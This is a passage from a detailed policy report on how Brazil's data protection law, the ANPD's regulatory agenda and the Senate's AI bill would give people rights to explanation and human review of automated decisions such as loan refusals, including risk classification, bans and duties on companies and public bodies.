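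Companies would also have to disclose automated decisions in their privacy notices. Respondents to the call disagreed on whether the LGPD already requires companies to tell people that they use AI. A privacy notice gives only modest help to applicants who do not know a program decided their case, since few people read one before applying for a loan.

### Who reviews, and how

The responses on human review are the hardest to interpret. The staff listed the possibility of review by a qualified person among the points of agreement, and reported a consensus that human review is needed when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. But in the same note they reported disagreement on whether human review is mandatory. The most likely explanation is that many respondents consider it desirable, but fewer believe the LGPD requires it.

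Respondents who opposed a duty of human review argued mainly that the legislature deliberately removed the human reviewer, that human review is expensive for businesses designed to run automatically, and that people have biases too, including a tendency to trust the machine. Some of them accepted that a company must at least consider the applicant's arguments, even if it uses software to do so. Among supporters, one respondent wanted a person to review and approve any automated decision that affects someone's life, however slightly. Another proposed prohibiting solely automated decisions that use sensitive data or data about children and older people, except under clear human supervision and with proven benefits. Furtado, a Brazilian data protection lawyer, points to responses that asked for a reviewer who can understand the decision and reverse it if necessary.

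The AGU summary of the draft does not include a human reviewer. Before the review, the company would have to offer an explanation and give the person five days to comment on correcting the data. It would have to answer the request for review within 30 days, and the review could not leave the person worse off. For instance, the bank could not respond to the applicant's complaint by cutting her existing overdraft. Associations at least a year old could represent their members, which might help people whose individual losses are too small to pursue. These rules would make a review more useful even if a program conducted it, but the summary does not require that program to differ from the one that rejected her.

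Agency staff disagreed most about deadlines for public bodies when the draft circulated internally in May and June 2025. Some argued that the LGPD leaves these deadlines to Brazil's access to information law. A person who loses a welfare benefit after an automated check could therefore face a different timetable from a customer rejected by a bank.

### Which legal bases allow automated decisions?

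The ANPD asked how consent and legitimate interest, two of the LGPD's legal bases for using personal data, apply to AI systems in general. Most answers dealt with training models, so they offer little guidance on which legal basis justifies using someone's data to decide their loan application.

Most respondents considered consent impractical, because people can withdraw it and a company may be unable to remove the effect of their data from a trained model. Most accepted legitimate interest if the company weighs its interests against people's rights. The LGPD does not allow legitimate interest as a basis for processing sensitive data, such as health records, and respondents disagreed about whether a company that collects such data by accident can still rely on legitimate interest. They also disagreed about gathering data from public websites.

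A bank can rely on credit protection as its legal basis instead. The ANPD's 2025–2026 agenda included clarifying the limits of that basis, but the agency had not started by August 2026. Respondents pointed out that financial regulation requires lenders to process certain data, so an applicant's right to object may be limited.

### The rulemaking since 2025

In December 2024 the board approved a 16-item regulatory agenda for 2025–2026. In the AI item, it promised guidance on interpreting Article 20. That item was in phase 1, which covered projects carried over from the previous agenda and took priority over the other phases. A separate phase 1 item on data subjects' rights also covered Article 20 and led to the draft regulation.

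Resolution 31/2025, of 22 December 2025, amended the agenda after Congress passed a law on protecting children online and the government put the ANPD in charge of enforcing it. The agenda grew to 19 items, and AI moved from item 7 to item 6 and stayed in phase 1. The following month, Machado and Santos (2026) reported in *Balanço Agenda Regulatória* that technical staff were still drafting the AI measure, a project they had opened in May 2024. The rights regulation was further along, but the board still had to decide whether to open the public consultation that the LGPD requires.

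In the document that opened the AI project, staff suggested that guides and technical studies might work better than regulation alone. But in the rights project, they compared doing nothing, publishing voluntary guides and issuing a binding regulation, and chose the regulation because they expected few companies to follow a guide. A binding regulation is better for the loan applicant because she could complain to the agency if the bank missed a deadline, and the agency could punish the bank.

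In Technical Note 20/2026, dated 31 August 2026, the ANPD (2026) proposed separating the subjects. The AI item would shrink to generative AI, and the review of automated decisions would become an item of its own. The staff justified the new item by the growing role of such decisions in credit, hiring, insurance, welfare and health care, the difficulty of examining opaque models, and court rulings such as those on ride-hailing drivers. They recommended a 45-day public call on the proposed agenda. The timetable in the draft, ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* (2026), is slow for the applicant's purposes:

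| Proposed item | What it would cover | Planned steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data subjects' rights | Procedures and deadlines for requests, including under Article 20 | Final approval in the first half of 2027 |
| Credit protection as a legal basis | Limits on using personal data to assess credit risk | Impact analysis in late 2027, consultation in early 2028, approval in late 2028 |
| Generative AI | Personal data in training and running generative models | Same as for credit protection |
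| Review of automated decisions | Review procedure, criteria for any human intervention, transparency duties | Impact analysis in early 2028, consultation in late 2028, no approval date |

Of the eight data protection items, the review of automated decisions is the only one with no date for final approval, so a dedicated rule would arrive in 2029 at the earliest. Nine other items concern children and online platforms, where the agency has new duties. The staff wrote that they had included a proposal on preventing bias in automated processing, but the draft has no separate item on it.

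Two of the items overlap, which makes the timing uncertain. The item on data subjects' rights still lists Article 20, so the deadlines and the ban on generic secrecy claims could take effect in 2027. But the ANPD could also move everything on automated decisions into the later item, and the applicant would then wait at least two more years for rules that the agency's staff drafted in 2025.

### What the agency can settle without Congress

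The LGPD empowers the ANPD to regulate data subjects' rights, so the agency can specify how the statute's existing words apply. It can set deadlines, define what an explanation must contain, require proof of trade secrecy and decide what evidence shows that an employee made a real decision. It could also announce when it will use its optional power to audit a system for discrimination.

The agency cannot extend Article 20 to a decision that a loan officer really makes with a program's help, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It also cannot abolish the protection for trade secrets or give people a right to refuse automated decisions altogether. Only Congress can make these changes.

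The legal basis for mandatory human review is less clear. One respondent to the call warned that the ANPD would create a parallel expectation with no basis in the LGPD. The 2019 veto supports that warning, since it also removed the instruction that the agency regulate human review. The counterargument is that the agency may still decide what makes a review effective. The ANPD's proposed agenda lists criteria for possibly requiring human intervention among the questions to resolve, so the agency has not ruled out a requirement.

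An ANPD rule requiring human reviewers in general would probably not survive a court challenge, because it would use regulation to undo the veto. A rule requiring every review to address the person's arguments and be capable of changing the result would be easier to defend. Companies could then use software that meets that standard, and would otherwise need human reviewers. The agency could also treat voluntary human review as a mitigating factor when it sets penalties, as some respondents suggested. To guarantee applicants a human reviewer, Congress would have to amend Article 20 or put the duty in another law, such as the consumer bill that a Chamber committee approved in June 2026.

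## What new rights would the AI bill give to people affected?

Articles 5 to 11 of the Senate text would cover decisions that Article 20 of the data law does not, including those a person makes with a program's help and those that use no personal data. The added protection would apply mainly to systems that the bill classes as high risk. Anyone affected by an AI system would have the right to know that they are dealing with one, as well as rights to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and have a human review the decision. Only the Senate has passed these articles, so the woman whose bank refused her a loan cannot use them yet.

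The rights belong to any "person or group affected". *Complementação de Voto*, the revised opinion Gomes presented as rapporteur on 28 November 2024, defines this as people on whom an AI system has a direct or indirect impact. They need not be the people whose data the system used. Article 11 of the bill lets people take a claim to the competent agency or to court, individually or collectively, so if a program marks down a whole neighbourhood, the residents could act together. This partly addresses Almada and Maranhão's criticism that Article 20 of the data law is a purely individual right.

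### Rights that apply to every AI system

Article 5 lists three rights that do not depend on the system's level of risk. The first is the right to information about one's interactions with AI, including that they are automated. Companies would have to provide this information free of charge, in an accessible form, using standard icons or symbols. The only exception is for systems dedicated exclusively to cybersecurity and cyberdefence.

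This right would help with a weakness in Article 20, which does not oblige a bank to tell an applicant that a program made the decision. However, the wording covers "interactions", which clearly include a chatbot that takes her application but arguably not a scoring program that runs in the background after she submits a form. A regulation could settle the point by treating the form as part of the interaction.

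The second item, on privacy and data protection, mostly refers back to the LGPD. In practice, it mainly confirms that the AI bill would leave the LGPD's Article 20 in place, so a person could use their rights under both laws.

The third item is a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have discriminatory bias corrected, whether direct or indirect. Gomes's draft defined indirect discrimination as the disadvantage that an apparently neutral criterion can cause. A postcode is the standard example, because a lender that never asks about race can still reject most Black applicants if it marks down the districts where they live. CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, called the inclusion of indirect discrimination fundamental, given the unforeseen effects of AI systems. But the definition is somewhat circular, because a neutral criterion counts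 only if it is unlawful or abusive. A bank would argue that the postcode predicts default, and a judge would have to decide whether that justifies using it.

Systems intended for vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities, would also have to use clear language suited to the users' age and cognitive capacity. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, proposes extending this requirement to systems that affect such groups. This is a good proposal because many older people have to use systems that are not intended for them in particular, such as a bank's app.

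The coalition also wants everyone to have a right to information about a system's capabilities and limitations, and a right to refuse the use of their data for training. Data Privacy Brasil makes a similar proposal on training in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), arguing that the LGPD's existing right to object has had little effect and that companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta have used their customers' data for training by default. Neither proposal is in the Senate text.

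### Rights that apply only to high-risk systems

Article 6 adds a right to an explanation, a right to contest the result and request a review, and a right to human review. Earlier drafts also gave people these rights wherever a system had "relevant legal effects", meaning negative legal consequences for someone's fundamental rights and freedoms. Gomes removed that test in November 2024 to tie the rights more closely to risk and give companies more legal certainty. In the same revision, he limited the "right to human determination" to high-risk AI. He reasoned that the rights to explanation, contestation and review already covered it and made it more precise.

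Tying the Article 6 rights to listed categories gives companies more certainty, because they can check in advance whether a system belongs to one but cannot always foresee which decisions will harm someone's rights. However, people harmed by a system outside those categories cannot use the Article 6 rights. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would extend the rights to anyone who can show danger or actual harm, whatever the system's classification. That would protect more people, though a company that had no reason to expect such requests might have nobody able to answer them.

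The loan applicant's rights under the bill would depend on whether credit scoring is classified as high risk. Idec (2024), a consumer organisation, complained in May 2024 that the draft then before the Senate committee did not classify it that way. If the final law also leaves it out, the bill would give her notice and protection from discrimination, but she would still depend on Article 20 for a review.

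The right to an explanation covers decisions, recommendations and predictions. Under Article 7 of the bill, the explanation must be free, use plain and accessible language, and help the person understand the result. This requirement is more specific than the duty to disclose "criteria and procedures" in Article 20 of the data law. The information provided must be sufficient, adequate and intelligible, subject to trade secrecy. The Senate text has no rule for conflicts between secrecy and a sufficient explanation, and leaves the details to regulation.

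Article 8 requires companies to enable the people in charge of an AI system to understand, interpret, decide and intervene. This human supervision covers the running of the system, unlike human review, which covers one decision after someone objects to it. A company need not provide supervision if it proves that this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then adopt effective alternative measures. The exemption covers only supervision, so a bank could not use it directly to refuse a human review. It could instead rely on the softer wording of Article 6, which makes human review depend on context, risk and the state of the art.

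| Right in the Senate text | Form and deadline | What may limit it or excuse a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI interaction (Article 5, I) | Free and accessible, with standard icons; no deadline | System used only for cybersecurity or cyberdefence |
| Privacy and data protection (Article 5, II) | As in the LGPD | As in the LGPD |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias (Article 5, III) | No set form or deadline | Covers only unlawful or abusive discrimination |
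| Explanation (Article 6, I, and Article 7) | Free and in plain language, within a "reasonable" time | Trade secrecy; state of the art |
| Contestation and review (Article 6, II) | No set form or deadline | State of the art |
| Human review of decisions (Article 6, III) | No set form or deadline | Context, risk and state of the art |

Articles 5 and 6 do not specify which company must answer requests to exercise these rights. Article 10 leaves this largely to the competent authority, which would work with the sector regulators on guidelines for exercising rights against each developer, distributor and deployer. The loan applicant would most obviously go to the bank, as the deployer, but until the guidelines exist, each company could refer her to the other.

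The reasonable time for giving an explanation depends on the system's complexity and the number of companies involved, so a bank that buys its program from a long chain of suppliers may get longer to reply. The authority must set deadlines and a simplified procedure for explanations, taking account of a company's size. The Senate text doesn't require the authority to do this for human review, though it could use its general power over how people exercise their rights. Companies with high-risk systems must also tell people how to make a request.

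### Can a company say that its model is too complex to explain?

Article 6 requires companies to implement the high-risk rights "considering the state of the art" and to always take effective and proportionate measures. Gomes's draft defined the state of the art as reasonable and available technical means, based on scientific evidence and established good practice. He added the qualification to tie the rights to what is technically feasible, with effective alternatives where something is not feasible.

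Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to delete this paragraph. The coalition endorses the view that a system is unfit for use if its developers and users cannot provide even a minimal explanation. The disagreement is over whether a company should be excused from explaining a model that cannot be explained, or should not use the model at all.

The coalition's position is persuasive for credit. A lender can choose a simpler model whose reasons it can state, and an applicant gains little from a slightly more accurate score that nobody can explain to her. The position is less persuasive for a program that finds tumours in medical scans. If an opaque program finds more tumours than an explainable one, a ban would harm patients, who can still have a doctor check the scan. A regulation could cover both cases by requiring a company that uses an opaque system to show that no explainable one would do the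 job nearly as well. The Senate text doesn't include this rule, but its requirement for "effective" measures would support it.

### How the rights compare with Article 20

| Test | Article 20 of the LGPD (in force) | Article 6 of the AI bill (passed by the Senate only) |
|---|---|---|
| Must software alone have made the decision? | Yes | No |
| Must a human conduct the review? | No, since the 2019 veto | Yes, for decisions, with the qualifications above |
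| Must the system use personal data? | Yes | No |
| Must the system be high risk? | No | Yes |

If an online shop's fraud filter closes a customer's account with no employee involved, Article 20 of the data law applies because the decision was fully automated and used the customer's data. The customer could use Article 6 of the AI bill to demand a human reviewer only if the filter counted as high risk.

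Suppose a university uses a program to rank applicants. The ranking largely determines who gets in, but a staff member reads each file and sometimes changes the result. Article 20 probably does not apply, because a person takes a real part in the decision. Gomes's draft classed as high risk systems that are a determining factor in selecting students, so under the bill a rejected applicant could demand an explanation of the ranking and contest it.

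The third test matters less often, since most decisions about individuals use their data. It would matter if a program rationed water among districts using only each district's total consumption. Residents could not invoke Article 20, but they could act as an affected group under the bill if the system was high risk.

The bill may not fully solve the problem of the bank employee who confirms a list of loan rejections with one click. The rights to explanation and contestation cover recommendations and predictions, so if the system was high risk, the applicant could challenge her score even though an employee confirmed the rejection. But the right to human review covers only "decisions". The bank could argue that the program only made a prediction and that a human employee has already made the decision. A court might well reject this argument, but adding "recommendations and predictions" to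 the item on human review would remove the doubt.

### The consumer bill's route to a human reviewer

On 23 June 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved a separate text by the deputy David Soares that merges three bills, PLs 4.089/2024, 5.441/2025 and 6.586/2025. According to TeleSíntese, it would let consumers appeal against an automated decision, request review by a person and ask for the criteria behind the decision, subject to trade secrecy. Its examples are credit analysis and support for medical diagnosis.

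For the loan applicant, this is better than the AI bill because it expressly covers credit, and TeleSíntese reports no requirement that the system be high risk. The diagnosis example also suggests that the right could apply where software only assists a professional, although the bill refers to automated decisions. Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI and explain the purpose of their algorithms. Consumers could have their data deleted from the databases used to train or run AI systems, except for credit information that companies handle in line with consumer and data protection law.

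However, the right belongs only to consumers. The Superior Court of Justice held in 2024 that a ride-hailing driver does not have a consumer relationship with the platform, so a blocked driver would probably get nothing from this bill. Job applicants and people claiming welfare benefits would have similar difficulty. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed amending the AI bill to guarantee human review of algorithmic decisions that affect workers' rights, but Gomes accepted his group of amendments only in part, by adding support for training programmes.

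As of early December 2026, the consumer bill's last reported step was the committee vote. The bill still needs further approval in the Chamber and then approval in the Senate. Because it started in the Chamber, it also lacks PL 2338/2023's exemption from archiving when the legislature ends, so the next Congress may have to revive it.

The science committee's other bill, PL 6706/25, deals with the data that AI systems use. It would mainly clarify existing law, because the LGPD already covers personal data regardless of the technology used to process them.

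### Does human review work?

Companies object to mandatory human review mainly because of its cost, which depends on how many people ask for it. If a lender rejects a million applications a year, 1% of those applicants request a review and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs 5,000 hours of work, or two or three full-time employees. But AI tools now make it easy to write a complaint, and if they raised the share to 20%, the lender would need about 50 employees. A large bank could afford either number. A start-up with fewer customers and the same share of requests would need fewer reviewers, but might employ nobody who understands credit.

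Companies can reduce the cost of human review by using software to handle data corrections and leaving objections to the criteria to a person. The Senate text seems to allow this, since it lets companies take proportionate measures.

Delay is a weaker objection, because a review happens only after a decision and only when someone asks for it. Approved loan applicants would still get their money within seconds. Delay is a bigger problem for an applicant who asks for a review, because the bill sets no deadline and a successful review may be worthless if it comes after she needed the loan.

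The most serious objection to a right to human review is that reviewers may simply agree with the program, which could make the right an empty formality. Gomes himself wrote that human operators may trust AI results too much and fail to question them, which can lead to wrong or unfair decisions if the data are biased. He was rejecting an amendment that would have taken AI systems used in the courts off the high-risk list if a human supervised them. His argument is a good reason not to exempt a system from other duties merely because a person is present.

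However, a person who reviews a complaint is better placed than one who approves a stream of results. The complaint may contain facts the program never had, such as that the missed payments belonged to someone with the same name, and it gives the reviewer a specific claim to accept or reject. Whether reviewers take it seriously depends on their time, their information and whether their employer lets them overrule the program. Regulators could check this by comparing how often reviews change the result. If a bank's reviewers upheld all of 10,000 contested refusals, the regulator would have reason to investigate. Articles 5 to 11 don't require companies to keep such figures.

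If a program predicts default better than loan officers do, even careful reviewers who overrule it will sometimes approve loans that people cannot repay. Reviews also favour people with the time and confidence to complain, who are often not those the program treats worst. Asking reviewers to look for missing facts and unfair criteria, instead of re-estimating the risk of default, would reduce the first problem. Collective claims under Article 11 could reduce the second, because an organisation could challenge a criterion on behalf of people who would never write to the bank.

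Coalizão Direitos na Rede is stricter about supervision. It considers human involvement essential for correcting bias, and would keep a high-risk system off the market if supervising it were impossible or took disproportionate effort. This would stop companies from building systems that run too fast to supervise and then using the speed as an excuse. But it could also ban automatic emergency brakes, which are useful because they act before a driver can. The Senate's exemption is more sensible for such devices, as long as the company has to prove to a regulator that it qualifies before putting the system into use. Article 8 requires proof but does not specify when the company must provide it or who must accept it.

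## How would the AI bill sort systems by risk, and what must companies do?

The AI bill would ban a few uses of AI as "excessive risk" and attach extra duties to a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Companies with any other system would have only general duties, mainly to keep it safe and respect the rights that apply at every level of risk. The category matters to the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because the bill's rights to an explanation and a human review cover only high-risk systems. The 2023 text listed credit scoring as high risk, but the Senate text does not name it. To get those rights, she would have to persuade a judge that a loan is an "essential" service or wait for a regulator to add credit to the list.

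Only the Senate has passed these rules. Gomes set them out in his draft of 28 November 2024. The Senate committee revised that draft on 5 December, and its changes included removing the provisions on social networks. Articles 12 to 30 kept their numbers.

### Who decides that a system is high risk?

Article 12 lets any developer, distributor or deployer carry out a preliminary assessment of its own system's risk level before selling or using it, but doesn't require one. The 2023 text was stricter. According to Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memo, developers had to classify their own systems and keep a record if they concluded that a system was not high risk.

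In November 2024, Gomes made this duty an optional "good practice," partly accepting an amendment from Senator Mara Gabrilli. In the same opinion, he rejected another senator's proposal to delete the assessment because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk. That reason seems to favor keeping it mandatory.

The bill instead rewards companies that do the assessment. They can use it as evidence of compliance, may get priority when they apply for certification, and may be treated more leniently if a regulator later punishes them. Regulators can also demand an assessment or ask to see an existing one. The ANPD, working with the sector regulators, can overrule a company's classification after notifying the company and hearing its defence, and can order a full algorithmic impact assessment if it gives reasons.

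A company that skips the preliminary assessment is still bound by any high-risk duties that apply, because those depend on what the system is used for. But the regulator then has no document to check, and it can only reclassify systems it knows about. Companies could now omit the most useful record in the 2023 text, the explanation of why they thought the rules did not apply to them.

Other articles still contain duties that depend on the assessment. Public bodies would have to publish their assessments of high-risk systems, and developers of high-risk systems would have to share theirs with regulators. It is unclear what they would have to publish or share if nobody had written an assessment.

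### What would the bill ban?

Article 13 prohibits developing, deploying or using AI systems:

- to induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- to exploit people's vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of inducing such behaviour;
- to assess someone's personality, characteristics or past behaviour in order to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime or other offence;
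- to rank people with a universal score that public bodies use, illegitimately or disproportionately, to control access to goods, services and public policies;
- as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention;
- that make it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material;
- to identify people remotely by their biometric data, live and in places open to the public, with four exceptions.

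Developers would also have to take measures against the use of their systems for these purposes.

The bill's ban on scoring covers only public bodies, so it would not apply to private credit scores. Its ban on autonomous weapons would not bind the armed forces in practice, because Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence.

The ban on predicting crime is worded too broadly. It is not limited to the police, and fraud is a crime, so read literally, it would stop a bank from using a customer's past behaviour to estimate the risk of fraud. The senators probably did not intend this. The ban also overlaps with the high-risk list, which allows administrative authorities to predict offences by profiling people if they meet extra duties. A tax office that predicts who will evade tax could therefore be breaking the law or running a permitted high-risk system, depending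 on which article a judge applies.

The provision on child abuse material could cover too many systems for a similar reason. Gomes drafted it to apply regardless of the developer's intention, but almost any capable image generator could produce such material if it had no safeguards. The duty to take preventive measures suggests a more workable reading, in which a developer complies if it has serious safeguards.

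### When could the police use live facial recognition?

The police could use live facial recognition in public in four situations:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Gathering evidence in a criminal investigation or trial | A judge must authorise it beforehand. There must be reasonable signs that the suspect took part, no other means of proof, and an offence that is not minor |
| Finding crime victims or missing people, or responding to a grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety | No prior authorisation |
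| Catching someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison | The police must inform a judge immediately |
| Recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants or court-ordered restrictions | The judge's role is limited to the original warrant or order |

In every case, the use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible official must review the system's match.

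The fourth exception could undo much of the ban. To find one person with an outstanding warrant, a camera has to scan everybody who walks past. Since there are always outstanding warrants, the police would always have a reason to scan. They could argue that permanent cameras in every large station meet the conditions, and the only obstacle would be the requirement of strict necessity.

The 2023 text allowed continuous remote identification for public security only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in an individual case. It had no exception for warrants.

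Gomes rejected an amendment to remove the ban, arguing that remote biometric identification makes errors, especially with marginalised groups. His argument also applies to the exceptions. Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station each day, five of whom are wanted, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Even if it flagged all five wanted people, it would also flag about 100 innocent people a day, so about 95% of its alerts would be wrong. A person would therefore have to review each alert before officers stopped anyone.

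The ban covers only live identification. Police could still search recorded footage for a face, although Article 22 would require an impact assessment before any public body used biometric identification. The 2023 text listed biometric identification in general as high risk, but the only biometric systems the Senate list retains are those that recognise emotions.

### Which uses are high risk?

Article 14 lists uses, so the same program can be high risk for one use and not for another. Gomes's draft had 13 items, and the committee removed the last one. The table marks the uses that lead to decisions about particular people.

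| High-risk use | About individuals? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity | No | Relevant risk to people's safety and of interrupting essential services |
| Education: admission, academic progress and monitoring of students | Yes | Must be a determining factor in admission or progress; monitoring only for security is excluded |
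| Work: recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance and access to self-employment | Yes | None specific |
| Access to essential public and private services, including welfare benefits | Yes | The service must count as essential |
| Prioritising emergency calls | Yes | None specific |
| Justice: helping judges to investigate facts and apply the law | Yes | Risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks are excluded |
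| Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | No | Relevant risk to physical safety |
| Health: support for diagnosis and medical procedures | Yes | Relevant risk to physical and mental integrity |
| Police analysis of large datasets to find patterns and behavioural profiles | Sometimes | None specific |
| Administrative investigations: weighing evidence or predicting offences | Yes | None specific |
| Emotion recognition from biometric data | Usually | Systems that only confirm a person's identity are excluded |
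| Migration and border control | Yes | None specific |

The item on work is broad enough to help ride-hailing drivers, whom the Superior Court of Justice does not consider employees. It covers access to self-employment and decisions to end working contracts, so a driver blocked by an app would have a good argument that the system was high risk.

A system in one of these fields is not high risk if it does not influence the result or performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a standard format would be exempt, but one that ranks them would not, even if a recruiter confirmed the ranking or made the final choice.

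The infrastructure item in Gomes's draft appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers safety devices only if they are not decisive for the result or for the operation of the service, which, read literally, exempts the devices that matter most. The Chamber should correct this if it amends the bill.

### How can the list change?

The SIA, the proposed network of regulators, could add uses to the list without a new act of Congress. Article 15 would require it to consider the probability and severity of harm and rely on at least one listed criterion, such as discriminatory bias, irreversible damage, significant effects on vulnerable groups or difficulty explaining or auditing the system. Article 16 would require public participation and an analysis of regulatory impact before any addition, and a transition period for companies.

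Sector regulators would have most of the influence over classification. Each would specify which uses within the Article 14 categories are high risk in its market and which are not, and the ANPD would publish a consolidated list. For instance, the health regulator could decide that wound-measuring software is not high risk. A company that disagrees with a classification could petition the regulators, attaching its preliminary assessment.

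Gomes removed one criterion, whether an organisation deploys the system on a large scale. He reasoned that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data, so the criterion could burden too many companies. But he seems to have confused the scale of the training data with the scale of deployment, which the 2023 text measured by the number of people affected, the geographical area, and the duration and frequency of use. A scoring program's errors do less damage if one small shop uses it than if every bank does, however much data it was trained on.

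### What happened to credit scoring and social networks?

Both were on the high-risk list at some point, but senators removed them at different times. The 2023 text, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), listed systems that assess people's ability to take on debt or set their credit rating. Senators had removed that item by May 2024, when Idec complained about its absence, so it was not part of the bargaining in December.

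The loan applicant could still argue that credit is an "essential" private service, but the argument against her is stronger. In her favor, the bill does not define the term, and people without credit may be unable to buy a home or keep a business running. But the 2023 text listed credit and essential services separately, which suggests that its drafters did not think one included the other, and the Senate then dropped credit. Brazil's strike law has an official list of essential services, which includes bank clearing but not lending. Her better hope is that the SIA adds credit scoring under Article 15, where the risk of discriminatory bias would be an obvious ground.

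The 2023 list did not include social networks. A later draft added systems that recommend and distribute content on a large scale to maximise the time people spend online, if they could pose relevant risks to freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. This item was still in Gomes's draft of 28 November. It was gone by the time the committee voted on 5 December, as ANPR (2024), the association of federal prosecutors, noted in its bulletin on Congress.

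The committee also removed Article 31, which would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information before a commercial release. It removed a criterion from Article 15 too, which Gomes cited as item XI. That criterion appears to have let regulators add systems because of risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression or the democratic process.

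*Brasil de Fato*, a left-wing news outlet, reported that the committee approved the bill after a deal between party groups (Brasil de Fato (2024)). The timing suggests that the cuts on platforms were part of the deal, but Gomes did not say so. According to the transcript of the vote, Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), he told the Senate that the item on platforms was too generic and that its imprecision could harm freedom of expression, among other things. The concern about expression is reasonable, but the charge of vagueness is less convincing. The item specified scale, degree of automation, commercial aim and type of risk, which is more detail than most of the surviving items give.

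The Senate postponed the floor vote from 5 to 10 December, and in a second deal the party groups agreed to withdraw their requests for separate votes on particular amendments. The log of the Senado Federal shows that Gomes's Liberal Party, the Workers' Party and the Progressistas had each filed one. Senator Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party had proposed amendments to restore the platform provisions, but Gomes recommended rejecting them and they never received a separate vote. Gomes assured his colleagues that the Chamber could improve the bill and that the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025.

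### Who must do what?

Article 18 divides the duties for high-risk systems between the developer and the deployer. Both need only make reasonable efforts, in line with the state of the art.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Record the governance measures taken during development and give the deployer what it needs to comply | Document the relevant stages of the system's life |
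| Testing | Test safety and log the system's operation so that others can check its accuracy and robustness | Document tests of reliability and safety, and check the results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination |
| Bias | Prevent and reduce bias where the risk comes from the system's application | The same |
| Human oversight | Provide information that lets people interpret the results | Document how far human supervision contributed to the results |
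| Impact assessment | Required for high-risk systems, depending on the developer's role | Required for high-risk systems or uses, depending on the deployer's role |

Distributors have the lighter duty of checking that a system meets these requirements before it goes on the market. All three must share information and give each other reasonable technical help, subject to trade secrecy.

The developer of a program that ranks job applicants would test it and explain its output, and the employer would watch for signs that it was rejecting older applicants, for example. This division makes sense because the developer knows how the program works and the employer sees how it affects applicants.

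For bias, Gomes's draft instead gives both parties the same duty, which applies when the risk of discrimination comes from the system's "application". But a hiring program often learns bias from past hiring decisions in its training data, which the developer usually chooses. The developer could argue that such bias does not come from the application, so the duty does not apply. The draft also requires the developer to test for safety, accuracy and robustness, but not explicitly for discrimination.

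A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes a developer. If a bank bought a program designed to choose customers for advertising and used it to approve loans, the bank would take on the developer's duties. Gomes rightly rejected an amendment that would have removed the change of purpose from this rule, because a new purpose can raise the risk without any change to the software.

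Sector regulators could relax or waive the duties. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, such as threats to life or grave violations of fundamental rights, but only after the regulators set a reporting deadline and define what counts as serious.

### How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

Articles 25 to 28 would require a much fuller study than the preliminary assessment. In the case of the hiring program, it would work like this:

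1. The developer assesses the program before putting it on the market. The employer may have to assess its own use of it as well.
2. Each can ask the other for the necessary information, subject to trade secrecy.
3. The assessment covers at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks and how well those measures work. For instance, the developer might find that the program marks down gaps in employment, which disadvantages mothers, remove that factor and then test whether the gap in results has closed.
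4. If the regulators require public participation, the company consults the public, for example by asking unions and job applicants about the program.
5. The developer shares the assessment with the regulators, and its conclusions become public, except for trade secrets. A public database would hold the published documents.
6. The company updates the assessment periodically, and at least whenever the system changes significantly. If it learns of a serious unexpected risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the regulators and the other companies in the chain, and where necessary the people affected.

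A company that already has to write a data protection impact report under the LGPD could combine the two documents.

The employer may not have to do an assessment. Article 25 places the duty on the developer or deployer that introduces a system or puts it "into circulation on the market". An employer that buys a program and uses it internally arguably does neither. The article also refers to high-risk "use", which suggests that senators wanted to include deployers, but regulators would have to clarify this.

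The 2023 text set out four stages for the assessment (preparation, understanding the risks, reducing them and monitoring) and required a professional or team with functional independence to carry it out. The Senate text leaves most of the method to regulators. Gomes told the Senate that the committee had made the rules on both assessments much more flexible out of respect for economic freedom.

The bill also does not specify what a private company must do if the assessment finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. These articles do not require the company to stop using the system, but it would have to publish that conclusion, which might deter it, and the regulators could intervene.

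### What extra duties would public bodies have?

Article 22 of the bill would require a public body to discontinue an AI system if an impact assessment identifies a risk that the body cannot eliminate or substantially reduce. The article covers federal, state and municipal administration, the administrative work of Congress and the courts, and private companies that run public services.

These bodies would also have to log who used a high-risk system, in which case and for what purpose. Anyone affected by a decision with relevant legal effects, or a significant impact on their interests, would have a right to an explanation and a review by a competent official. Unlike the general right to human review, this right is not limited by the state of the art. A person who lost a welfare benefit would therefore have a stronger claim to human review than a customer rejected by a bank.

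The Senate text dropped the 2023 text's requirement that public bodies hold a consultation and a public hearing before using a high-risk system. A hearing for every such system would have burdened small towns, but it would have let people object before a program cut their benefits. The ANPD would give systems already in use when the law takes effect a "reasonable" period to comply.

### What about general-purpose models?

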